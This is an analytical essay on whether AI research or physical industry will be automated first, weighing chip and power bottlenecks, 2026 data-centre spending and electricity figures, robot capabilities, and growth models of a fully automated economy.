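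The post supposes that AGI makes engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and quickly trains enough technicians to end the shortage of people who can maintain a fab. It argues that without humanoid robots the physical limits would remain, because ASML depends on specialised suppliers with their own production limits. If half of an 18-month lead time is engineering and the other half is machining, assembly and testing, making engineering 100 times faster cuts the lead time to just over nine months. Making engineering 1,000 times faster saves only another two or three days.

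This argument is strong while AI can do cognitive work but not physical work. It is weaker once robots can staff the suppliers' workshops, although someone still has to build the extra workshops before they can supply extra parts.

Paying suppliers more can also shorten the wait. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the expansion of data centres, argues this using the example of gas turbines, whose manufacturers together invest about $5 billion a year. If the large cloud companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is about 7% of a data centre's cost, so doubling its price would add only about 7% to the total.

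The essay predicts something similar for most data centre components. The argument is weaker for finished chips. In Binder's model of the automated economy, semiconductors make up about half of a data centre's capital, so doubling their price would raise the total capital cost by about half. The argument is stronger further up the supply chain. Lithography machines are only one part of the cost of a chip, and the mirrors and lasers inside them are a smaller part still, so chipmakers could afford to pay those suppliers a great deal to expand early. The turbine example can't show how much faster the suppliers would deliver, because even a supplier with 20 years' worth of investment money still has to train people, build plants and test the results.

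### Is chipmaking the bottleneck to annual doubling?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. His critics suspect that leading-edge chip production would be the hardest part of the economy's physical capital to double, and that doubling it every year with present technology would be difficult. Binder doesn't see how chips could be the bottleneck, because they are such a small part of the capital an automated economy needs.

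This follows from Binder's figures for the cost of AI workers. A server with eight of the current AI chips costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server can replace about 130 people, partly because it runs day and night while an employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Replacing a billion workers would take around 7.7 million servers, with 62 million chips, and cost $3.3 trillion. That is a huge order, but it comes to only about five cents of capital for every dollar of yearly wages replaced, and half of that capital is chips.

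The critics reply that the main problem is chipmaking's great complexity and long lead times, not cost. They doubt that even a massive increase in spending could make up for these, though they allow that the trouble might start at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

Binder replies that an economy can compensate for long lead times by making the sector larger. If fabs take three years to build and the number in operation doubles every year, there must be seven under construction for each one running, compared with one if they take a year to build. Seven to one is affordable if fabs are a small share of all capital, and unaffordable if they are a large one. So the share determines whether the economy could pay for the expansion, but even a cheap input can hold everything up if nobody can make more of it in time.

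Binder and his critics disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Binder estimates how fast production could grow if factories were already in the right proportions for growth, which he distinguishes from how fast it could grow from the factories that exist today. Chips needn't slow growth in an economy with seven fabs under construction for each one running. Today's economy is nothing like that, and the critics' worry applies to the years it would take to get there. Binder also says that he hasn't examined chipmaking in detail, and that his data could hide a bottleneck by merging chipmaking into a larger sector.

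Binder's cost estimate is also uncertain. The plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, but his pessimistic case raises computing costs only tenfold. At 100 times the central estimate, replacing a dollar of yearly wages would require about five dollars of data centre capital, so chips would no longer be a minor expense. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects this to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Whether it continues to fall depends on whether the software loop can still produce further improvements.

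Older kinds of chip might offer a way around the EUV bottleneck, since EUV machines are needed only for the finest circuits. Manufacturers could expand production of older chips much more easily, but these chips use more silicon and electricity for the same computation. That might be acceptable for controlling a factory robot, which costs far more than the computing it uses, but much less so for training frontier models, where computing is most of the expense.

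So a shortage of advanced chips would probably slow AI progress more than industrial growth. Binder's critics don't expect chips to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but they think it quite plausible that chips will soon limit AI, before money or energy does. If software gains had already run out by then, AI progress could stall until new fabs were built, while other kinds of automated factories kept multiplying.

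## Is the physical build-out already coming first?

Companies are already expanding the supply of chips and electricity for AI without waiting for automated factories, and they are building data centres at record cost before any intelligence explosion. If this construction is the beginning of a material singularity, then the material singularity has started first. If it is an ordinary investment boom, we still don't know which would come first, although the boom affects what an intelligence explosion could do once it began.

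### The size of the build-out

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which goes on data centres. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is about 0.6% of world GDP, which is about $120 trillion. It is also equivalent to about 2.3% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, though some of the money is spent abroad.

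Spending can rise because prices rise, so physical quantities measure the build-out better. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the fullest figures. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts electricity use by data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. Use by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%.

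World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres used 1.7% of it. (They used 1.5% of the electricity generated, because power stations produced 32,402 TWh, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), and some of that never reaches a customer.) World consumption grew by 3%, or about 830 TWh, and data centres account for about 70 TWh of the increase, roughly a twelfth. Electricity use outside data centres grew by 2.8%, so data centres made very little difference to the total.

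The largest AI sites are growing much faster. The IEA tracks 93 of them by satellite, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their total capacity rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026. When complete, the sites should reach about 50 GW, which would raise the average per site from about 180 megawatts (MW) to 540 MW. Even at full power all year, 17 GW of capacity would use 149 TWh, about 0.5% of the world's electricity consumption.

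Tenfold growth in two years probably overstates how fast AI computing is expanding, because it was measured only at data centres that are new or being extended. The worldwide stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, doubling every 14 to 17 months, depending on whether the count ends in 2025 or 2026.

The table converts the latest growth rates into doubling times.

| Quantity | Latest growth | Doubling time at that rate |
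|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 93 large AI sites | Tenfold in two years | 0.6 years |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 84% in a year | 1.1 years |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% in a year | 1.7 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% in a year | 4.4 years |
| World electricity use | 3% in a year | 23 years |

Growth is slower further from AI chips. The rates in the first two rows match the pace Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, and the last row is ordinary economic growth. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17% a year and all other use by 2.8%, data centres would take about 31 years to use as much electricity as everything else combined.

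Electricity use also understates the growth in what AI systems do. The IEA finds that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy per AI task at least tenfold each year. With a tenfold efficiency gain and 50% more electricity, AI data centres could do 15 times as many tasks of a fixed kind, mostly because of the efficiency gain. In practice, users have moved to harder tasks, such as video generation and long chains of actions by AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Part of the efficiency gain comes from new chips, so it also depends on chip factories.

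### What limits construction now

The surge in spending has barely changed the forecast for electricity. In 2025 the agency projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a peer reviewer of that projection, points out that a year later the agency raised the figure to just 950 TWh. By November 2026 the projection had reached 1,000 TWh. At that level, data centres' electricity use would double in about five years, while the four companies' spending would double more than four times at its present pace. The IEA says bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing make faster growth before 2030 less likely, despite booming investment.

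Connecting to the grid is one of the slowest steps. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure includes power stations and storage as well as large users such as data centres, so it doesn't measure demand. Better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 GW connect in the near term. The remaining projects need new lines. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), a renewable power plant takes one to five years, about the same as some very large data centres, while transmission works take three to five times longer.

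Some developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity from gas, but they still have to wait for equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a buyer may wait around five years for delivery (for transformers, the wait averages two to three years). A data centre that relies on its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15–27 GW of data-centre power by 2030. The turbine market is an early test of the argument that rich buyers can pay suppliers to expand sooner. So far, turbines remain scarce despite the increase in orders. This doesn't refute the argument, because factories that suppliers started in 2025 would hardly be delivering yet, but it shows that extra spending takes years to increase the supply of equipment.

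Delays have begun to affect spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Five billion dollars is a small part of $170 billion, but the company had the money and couldn't spend it on time.

Many announced projects will never be built. For example, Fermi America planned a 17 GW data centre in Amarillo, Texas, which would match the present combined capacity of all 93 sites that the agency tracks. In April 2026 the project had no tenant, buildings or chief executive, according to the trade site Energy Central.

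Local opposition also limits the build-out. Residents object to noise, water use and the risk of higher electricity bills, and in Texas their objections have reached the state government. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data centre seeking a connection through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) explains that no more of these projects could move forward until the audit was complete. The order did not apply to data centres already in operation. ERCOT had to delay Batch Zero, its joint review of large connection requests. The requests in the queue total an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), almost four times the capacity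 of all the world's data centres, which is about 120 GW.

Abbott widened the pause on 21 September. He told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, and barred other state agencies from approving them until the audit had supplied the information he wanted. Developers must disclose how much power and water they expect to use, their cooling technology, their subsidies and their owners. The September directive has no fixed end date (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It is unclear how much the pause will slow construction. In mid-August, before the extension, policy watchers doubted that the audits would slow growth much (Cobler, *Data center audit lacks specifics*, 2026). An audit that only cleared speculative requests out of the queue might even help serious projects. Still, one governor could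 stop approvals within a day in one of the main centres of construction, and cleverer AI wouldn't by itself have changed that.

### Does this count as the start of a material singularity?

AI progress has so far depended on construction, because each generation of frontier models has needed more compute. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more data centres, which creates a kind of feedback loop. Major AI providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over a year, according to the IEA.

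The expansion reaches beyond data centres. Fatih Birol, who heads the International Energy Agency, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the past ten, Infobae reports. He links the increase to electric vehicles and air conditioning as well as to AI. The agency's forecasts for growth in world electricity demand are more modest, at 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

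The build-out nevertheless isn't an industrial explosion, because human labour still limits it. Data centres produce computation, which can't yet pour concrete or wind a transformer. Builders, electricians and factory workers do these jobs, so building twice as fast takes about twice as many of them unless each gets more done. Spending revenue on more data centres doesn't remove this limit. Railway companies also used fares and investors' money to lay more track, and the railways grew very quickly for a time, but they still needed labourers to build them.

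Even very high forecasts of data-centre construction imply much slower growth than a material singularity would. Investment in AI data centres could reach $32 trillion by 2050, more than the world spent on railways, electrification and the internet combined, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over about 25 years, this is $1.3 trillion a year, which is roughly 1% of today's world GDP and little more than twice the $565 billion that the world invested in data centres in 2025. The forecast doesn't model an industrial explosion, so it can't rule one out.

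Spending on data centres has been rising by more than 80% a year mainly because companies are moving money and workers from other uses, and there is a limit to how much they can move. The world invests about a quarter of its GDP, or $30 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing at 84% a year, it would equal all of today's investment in about six years.

The companies are already close to a nearer limit, which is their own cash. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. Fitzgerald's spending figure for the same months is $515 billion, so the two evidently count slightly different things. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports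 a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow. Borrowing can cover this gap only as long as lenders expect AI to earn the money back. In an industrial explosion, by contrast, earlier machines would produce the extra ones, and other industries wouldn't have to shrink to make room.

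So the data-centre build-out prepares for an intelligence explosion, and possibly for an industrial one, but it isn't yet the start of a material singularity. It does make it more likely that the intelligence explosion would come first. At Binder's prices, $730 billion would buy about 1.7 million AI servers, which on his central estimate could do the work of about 220 million people, if software existed that could do their jobs. The second figure is as uncertain as his estimate of the brain's computing power, and some of the spending goes on other things. But if it is even roughly right, there would already be a great deal of hardware to run AI able to do most cognitive work. Automating physical work, by contrast, would need robots that factories haven't yet built in large numbers.

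### Measurements that would show a change

The most direct sign would be a steep fall in the human labour needed for each new megawatt of data centres and power supply. The count would have to include work in suppliers' factories as well as on the building site, because a company that ordered prefabricated parts could otherwise appear to have automated work that had only moved to a factory. If yearly construction doubled several times while total hours of human work stayed the same, labour would no longer be limiting how fast construction grew.

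Prices and delivery times would also help show whether a material singularity had begun. Rising orders for turbines and transformers now lengthen waits and raise prices, because the factories that make them can't expand quickly. If machines were building those factories, output could rise steeply while waits got shorter and prices fell. Falling prices alone wouldn't show that this was happening, since a collapse in demand would also lower them.

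Electricity statistics would show whether fast growth had spread to the rest of industry. For world consumption to double in a year, it would have to rise by 28,600 TWh, about 34 times the increase in 2025. Doubling in five years would require growth of about 15% a year, four times the agency's forecast for 2027. No ordinary investment boom would produce either rate worldwide, but both would be late signs. A self-copying industry that used 0.1% of the world's electricity and doubled every year would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth in world consumption in its first year, and about 1.6 points in its fifth. To notice it earlier, observers would have to find out how much of the output of robot and machine-tool factories goes into building more such factories, and how many people that work still requires.

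## Which would be automated first, AI research or physical work?

A software intelligence explosion can begin once AI does most AI research, while an industrial explosion can't begin until machines do most of the physical work of mining, manufacturing and construction. Which explosion starts first therefore depends on which kind of work AI takes over first. Forethought expects it to be AI research, but other researchers think AI will spread through ordinary jobs before it can replace scientists.

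### The case for AI research

Forethought expects AI to learn cognitive work before physical work, partly because there is far more data on it. Office workers produce documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, which show how people do the job. Comparable data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. AI research is also narrower than physical work as a whole. And because it takes place on computers, an automated researcher doesn't have to deal with dropped parts, worn bearings or wet building sites.

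The technologies behind the two explosions also improve at different speeds. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. At these rates, a dollar would buy at least 64 times as much AI work after four years (16-fold from algorithms and fourfold from chips), while robots would become 2 to 16 times as efficient.

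These rates support the claim that the intelligence explosion would move faster, but they are weaker evidence that it would start first. The range for robots is a rough judgement, and we can't predict a date from a rate of improvement without knowing how far the technology still has to go. If robots were already almost good enough to replace factory workers, physical work could be automated before AI research, even with robots improving slowly. Robots also run on AI software, so they benefit from its progress.

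A clearer difference is that AI models can be copied faster than robots can be built. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can run millions of copies on existing chips. If someone designed a perfect humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would still need years to produce millions of them. So even if AI learned to do research and to control robots on the same day, research would probably accelerate first. The exception would be if manufacturers had already built many robots before anyone had software that could make good use of them.

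### Would AI spread through ordinary jobs first?

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil reject this order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue partly that research contributes less to growth than people suppose. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about a fifth of that growth (0.4 percentage points) to private and public R&D, about half to giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The American economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI companies will earn most of their revenue by automating ordinary work.

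Barnett and Erdil may well be right about the revenue, but that doesn't show which would be automated first. AI research is a very small part of the economy, and if automating it made AI better at every other job, most of the resulting value would appear in other industries. They also observe that companies capture only part of the benefit of their R&D, which reduces the incentive to automate it. This applies less to an AI company, which can use a better training method in its next model before competitors learn of it. AI companies also pay their researchers very highly, so replacing them with AI could be worthwhile even if the AI were expensive to run.

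Barnett and Erdil also think a researcher's job requires such a broad set of abilities that AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. Their example is a set of 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling tissue samples, operating equipment, coordinating with colleagues or keeping a long project on course.

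Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however, because AI researchers mostly write programs, run them and study the results, rather than handle tissue samples. Barnett and Erdil's classification also puts planning a study in the same category as preparing a cell sample, since neither is purely a matter of reasoning. Coding agents have since become better at carrying a project through many steps, which they can do without any physical abilities. Anthropic estimated that AI did 26% of its R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that research is among the last jobs to change. But 26% is far from the whole job, and Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI R&D.

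Barnett and Erdil also doubt that automating AI research would be enough to transform AI. If research effort were the only input, they would consider a software explosion about as likely as not. But they expect the need for experiments, and so for compute, to hold it back. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the elasticity between researchers and compute were the same, they argue, the software loop would fizzle out before AI became ten times as efficient. In Davidson's example, the speed-up is limited to roughly 30-fold at an elasticity of 0.83. At 0.7, that limit falls to about fivefold if researchers and compute have equal weight. Manufacturing is only an analogy, though, and Barnett and Erdil acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research.

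If they are right, further progress would depend on more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. Broad automation would then drive the decisive gains in AI, in what they call a "general automation explosion". Tamay Besiroglu, who ran Epoch AI with Erdil before the two launched Mechanize to automate all work, makes a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He says the term "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because both name only one part of a wider transformation.

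Davidson gives the main reply in the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*. He suggests that when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, it may already be able to do 40% or 50% of those in AI R&D. AI progress would then speed up while most jobs had hardly changed, and AI might go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about a year. He also considers AI that makes AI researchers about five times as productive, which is close to the sixfold maximum that Tadepalli's central estimate allows when AI does half of the tasks. Davidson presents the jump from 20% to 100% as an intuition. Barnett and Erdil would dispute this step because they expect compute to run short along the way.

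Even if Barnett and Erdil are right, factories needn't start copying themselves before AI research takes off. The ordinary work they advise AI companies to automate is office work, such as browsing the internet and using commercial software. AI that did all of this still couldn't dig ore or assemble a motor. Office work could be automated first, then AI research, then physical work.

### Christiano's forecast

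Paul Christiano's 2018 forecast seems at first to support broad automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes him as expecting a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight, four, two and one years requires average annual growth of about 9%, 19%, 41% and 100% respectively, compared with roughly 3% today. The usual reason for expecting this sequence is that useful but imperfect AI will exist before extremely powerful AI, and companies will use it as soon as it is profitable.

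One objection is that AI might improve too quickly for this. If it went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them within a year, most companies would still be deciding how to use the earlier version when the later one arrived, and there wouldn't be time for four years of rapid growth in between.

But Christiano's forecast could come true even then, because it is about output, not AI capability. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated at the start of a year, but slow construction and equipment shortages limit growth in world output to 10% that year, then 20%, 30% and 40% in the next three. After four years, output would be 2.4 times as high without having doubled in any single year. The slower the physical economy responds to better AI, the more time there is for a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. So a forecast of gradual growth in output is compatible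 with an intelligence explosion that comes first and takes only months.

### Would AGI bring robots with it?

Binder thinks the gap between AGI and capable robots would be short, because robots mainly lack intelligence, which AGI would supply. Binder argues that the hardware has been good enough for a long time. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but someone had to program every movement in advance, at great cost, because the arms could neither see nor think.

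His best evidence comes from machines under human control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In each case the machine did skilled work once a competent mind directed it. Skilled work may not require elaborate hands. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

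Binder then argues that AI able to do every remote job would be competent enough to direct such machines. Remote work includes mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of it would require real-time control, spatial reasoning, the ability to predict how objects move, and continual learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They name control and cost as the main barriers to dextrous robots, and they think control depends on better algorithms and more computation, which an intelligence explosion would provide.

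Binder's AGI would be able to do "every remote job". An AI system could be excellent at machine learning research without being able to do all remote work, and AI research might not need the abilities that a robot needs. AI research could then accelerate well before Binder's AGI existed, and might not lead to it quickly. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D isn't sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. Physical control could be one of the domains where AI lags, particularly if it requires data that only robots can collect. Binder thinks that current systems aren't close to AGI.

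The evidence from remote control also has limits. Binder notes that remote operation has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. Those cases show that machines can do skilled work, but they are weak evidence that machines can do it cheaply enough to replace workers in an ordinary factory. People with one split hook usually have a natural hand as well, so what they can do is limited evidence of what hooks can do alone.

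### What can robots do in 2026?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate whether humanoid robots are of little use today because of their brains or their bodies. Cotra thinks the brains are more likely the problem, as they were with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, as their interviewer summarises him, argues that no existing sensor can record the signals a hand relies on, so nobody can collect the data to train a robot on them. The usual reply is that robots could combine other sensors, as self-driving cars add laser and radar to their cameras.

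Lee's second doubt is about durability. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot saves $720 a day and pays for itself in six weeks. But if it had to go back to the factory after every week of work, it would save only about $5,000 between repairs. If each repair cost that much or more, including transport and lost time, the robot would never pay for itself, however good its software was.

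It is therefore important to distinguish between what robots have done in demonstrations and what they do day after day.

| Machine | What controls it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Movements programmed in advance | Decades of factory work |
| Remote manipulators | A human operator | Skilled work since the late 1940s |
| Delivery robots and driverless taxis | Software for one job | Commercial service |
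| Robots that fold laundry or assemble boxes | AI trained on recordings of human operators | Demonstrated skills |
| ENPIRE | AI that runs its own robot experiments | Research demonstration |

The machines with the longest operating records are either narrow or under human control. General-purpose machines are newer, and most of the evidence about them concerns what they can do, not how long they can keep doing it. Binder reports that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that large language models can direct robot arms, drones and robot dogs, but he gives no figures for how often a person has to step in. Robots also appear much more dexterous when a person controls them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, compared general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person, but they also mention a paid advertisement in which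 a surgical robot under human control peeled a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside.

ENPIRE is most relevant to the shortage of data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes it as software from researchers with NVIDIA that puts physical robots through the same cycle of experiment and execution that AI agents follow on a computer. If robots can choose their own experiments and learn from the results, people no longer need to demonstrate each skill. Clark calls it a crude self-improvement loop, but even a refined one could run only as fast as physical events allow. If an attempt takes one minute, a robot can make 1,440 attempts a day, and making 100 times as many a day requires 100 robots. Simulation could replace some of these attempts, but only to the extent that it matches how real grippers and objects behave.

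Putting robots into commercial service also takes time. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, which makes delivery robots for pavements. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. They still aren't everywhere, though the company has grown a great deal. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of low profit margins, repairs and the work needed to make the robots more reliable. He also points to Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago. The remaining cases took unpredictably long, and now that the cars work, the company still needs years to expand. A much more capable AI might not face the same delays, since it could help with the engineering. But both examples suggest that physical work may not be automated until long after the first good demonstration.

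### The last few per cent of physical work

Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it when it breaks. For most tasks, this is cheaper than using a humanoid robot that does everything.

The work that people still have to do may not hold back growth for long. Binder calculates that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone whose work has been automated can move to the remaining tasks. If people had to do only 1% of tasks, production could grow 100-fold. Lee in effect answers that workers can't move so freely. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be at the mine and have the right skills. Binder's multiples are therefore upper limits, though even a fraction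 of them would be explosive growth.

Some of the missing skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be able to work out the rest by trial and error.

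Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without any human labour, including by running the mines, power plants and chip factories it depends on. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. But he accepts that AI could make all the high-level decisions in a society, directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or longer before robots could affordably do everything that people do. He therefore agrees with Forethought that cognitive automation would come first, although he expects a much longer gap before physical automation.

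Cotra also considers a route that doesn't depend on better humanoid robots. Superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and existing robots in laboratory research, and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. On this route the intelligence explosion would have to come first, because people alone wouldn't know how to build the machines. The material singularity could come first only if ordinary engineering made robots good enough while AI research remained hard to automate, but evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research will be automated before physical work.

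### A stronger feedback loop with a later start

Forethought's researchers nevertheless think the argument for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for industry than for software. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this claim in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought conversation released on the podcast *ForeCast* on 22 January 2026. The claim is compatible with their view that the intelligence explosion would start first, because a feedback loop can be more certain to work and still start later.

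*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if an automated economy doubles everything that makes robots and AI, including the factories, mines, power stations and chip plants, it can make twice as much with its existing methods. If the larger population of AI systems also improves those methods at all, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. A guest on Hear This Idea (2024) explains that ideas make this possible because they can be shared. A hundred people need a hundred computers, but they can all use the same rule of calculus.

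Industry can grow by building a second factory like the first, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't double its AI workforce by repeating what it did before. It has to discover something new each time, and r may be too low for the software loop to keep going. The industrial loop would keep going without any new ideas until natural resources became scarce. It can also make more hardware, while the software loop is limited by the hardware it has.

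This assumes that machines have replaced human labour. Until then, labour is an input that the economy can't double at will. Epoch AI puts the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. If all other inputs have a combined elasticity of 0.4, doubling everything except human labour multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of only 32%. As machines take over a share *a* of the work, the exponent rises to 0.4 + 0.6*a*, because the economy can double that share of its labour too.

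| Share of work that machines do | Output after doubling everything except human labour | Efficiency gain needed for a full doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 times | 52% |
| 50% | 1.62 times | 23% |
| 90% | 1.92 times | 4% |
| All | 2 times | None |

The last column shows how much more efficient production would have to become with each doubling to keep growth from slowing. At 90% automation, a gain of about 4% is enough, so an industrial explosion might begin somewhat before full automation. In the formula, machines and people can substitute for each other fairly easily. If the remaining human tasks were harder to do without, as in Lee's example of the mine, machines would have to do more of the work before growth could sustain itself.

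## How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

If machines did all the work of production, an economy could double its output by building a second copy of itself. Its growth rate would then depend on how long its equipment took to make more equipment. Most calculations give a doubling time of about a year with present technology. That is slower than the later doublings of a software explosion, but more than 20 times as fast as the current doubling of world electricity use.

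### Why labour limits growth today

Investors can double an economy's machines and buildings, but not its workers. With the elasticity of 0.4 used earlier for all inputs except labour, doubling capital five times would give the economy 32 times as much capital but only four times as much output.

Such growth can't be sustained because equipment wears out. Suppose that replacing worn-out equipment takes 15% of output at the start. After the five doublings there is eight times as much equipment per unit of output, so replacing it would take 120% of output. The stock of equipment would stop growing well before that. This helps explain why rich economies reinvest so little. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

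The economist Robin Hanson describes what would change in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, he argues. If they could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy would follow what economists call an AK model. Output is A × K, where K is the stock of capital, now including robots, and A is the yearly output of each unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

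growth rate = s·A − δ

No term in this formula shrinks as capital accumulates. Suppose capital is worth three years of output (A = 1/3) and 5% of it wears out each year. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output then grows by 1.7% a year, and one that reinvests everything grows by 28%. Today's economy couldn't sustain 28% growth because it would run out of workers, but an economy that manufactures its workers could. It could grow even faster by concentrating on industries that need less capital and by running its plants at night.

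Hanson also thinks the labour-from-factories explosion would come first, because an intelligence explosion would need machines at least as smart as people, and such machines would already have set off the other. This doesn't follow if AI can take over AI research while it is still unable to do most other jobs, as the evidence from 2026 suggests. His argument also leaves out the years manufacturers would need to build the robots. Hanson considers a doubling every month or so plausible, but he doesn't trace the supply chains behind the factories, and calculations that include them give slower growth.

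### The payback time of a robot

Binder's $30,000 robot replaces labour at $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does work worth about $263,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but manufacturers make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. Binder considers a mass-production cost below $100,000 plausible, judging by the cost of making cars. At $100,000 the payback time is 20 weeks, and at $250,000 it is just under a year.

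Even a robot that wore out quickly would cost less per hour than the worker. A $30,000 robot would cost $3.42 for each hour it worked if it lasted a year, and about $14 if it lasted three months. These figures leave out repairs, electricity and the computing that controls the robot, but on Binder's central estimate the computing earns back its cost in about 17 days.

A robot with a payback time of six weeks would earn enough in that time to buy another, but only if somebody could make one. To double the supply of robots every six weeks, manufacturers would also have to keep doubling the factories, the smelters that supply them with metal and the power stations that run both. The short payback time shows that robots would be a small part of the cost of an automated economy, so how fast the economy could grow depends mostly on its other equipment.

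### The von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth that a set of industries can sustain when each needs the others' products. In a simple example, an economy has one kind of machine and one material, steel. In a year, a machine can either make two tonnes of steel or use up one tonne to make another machine.

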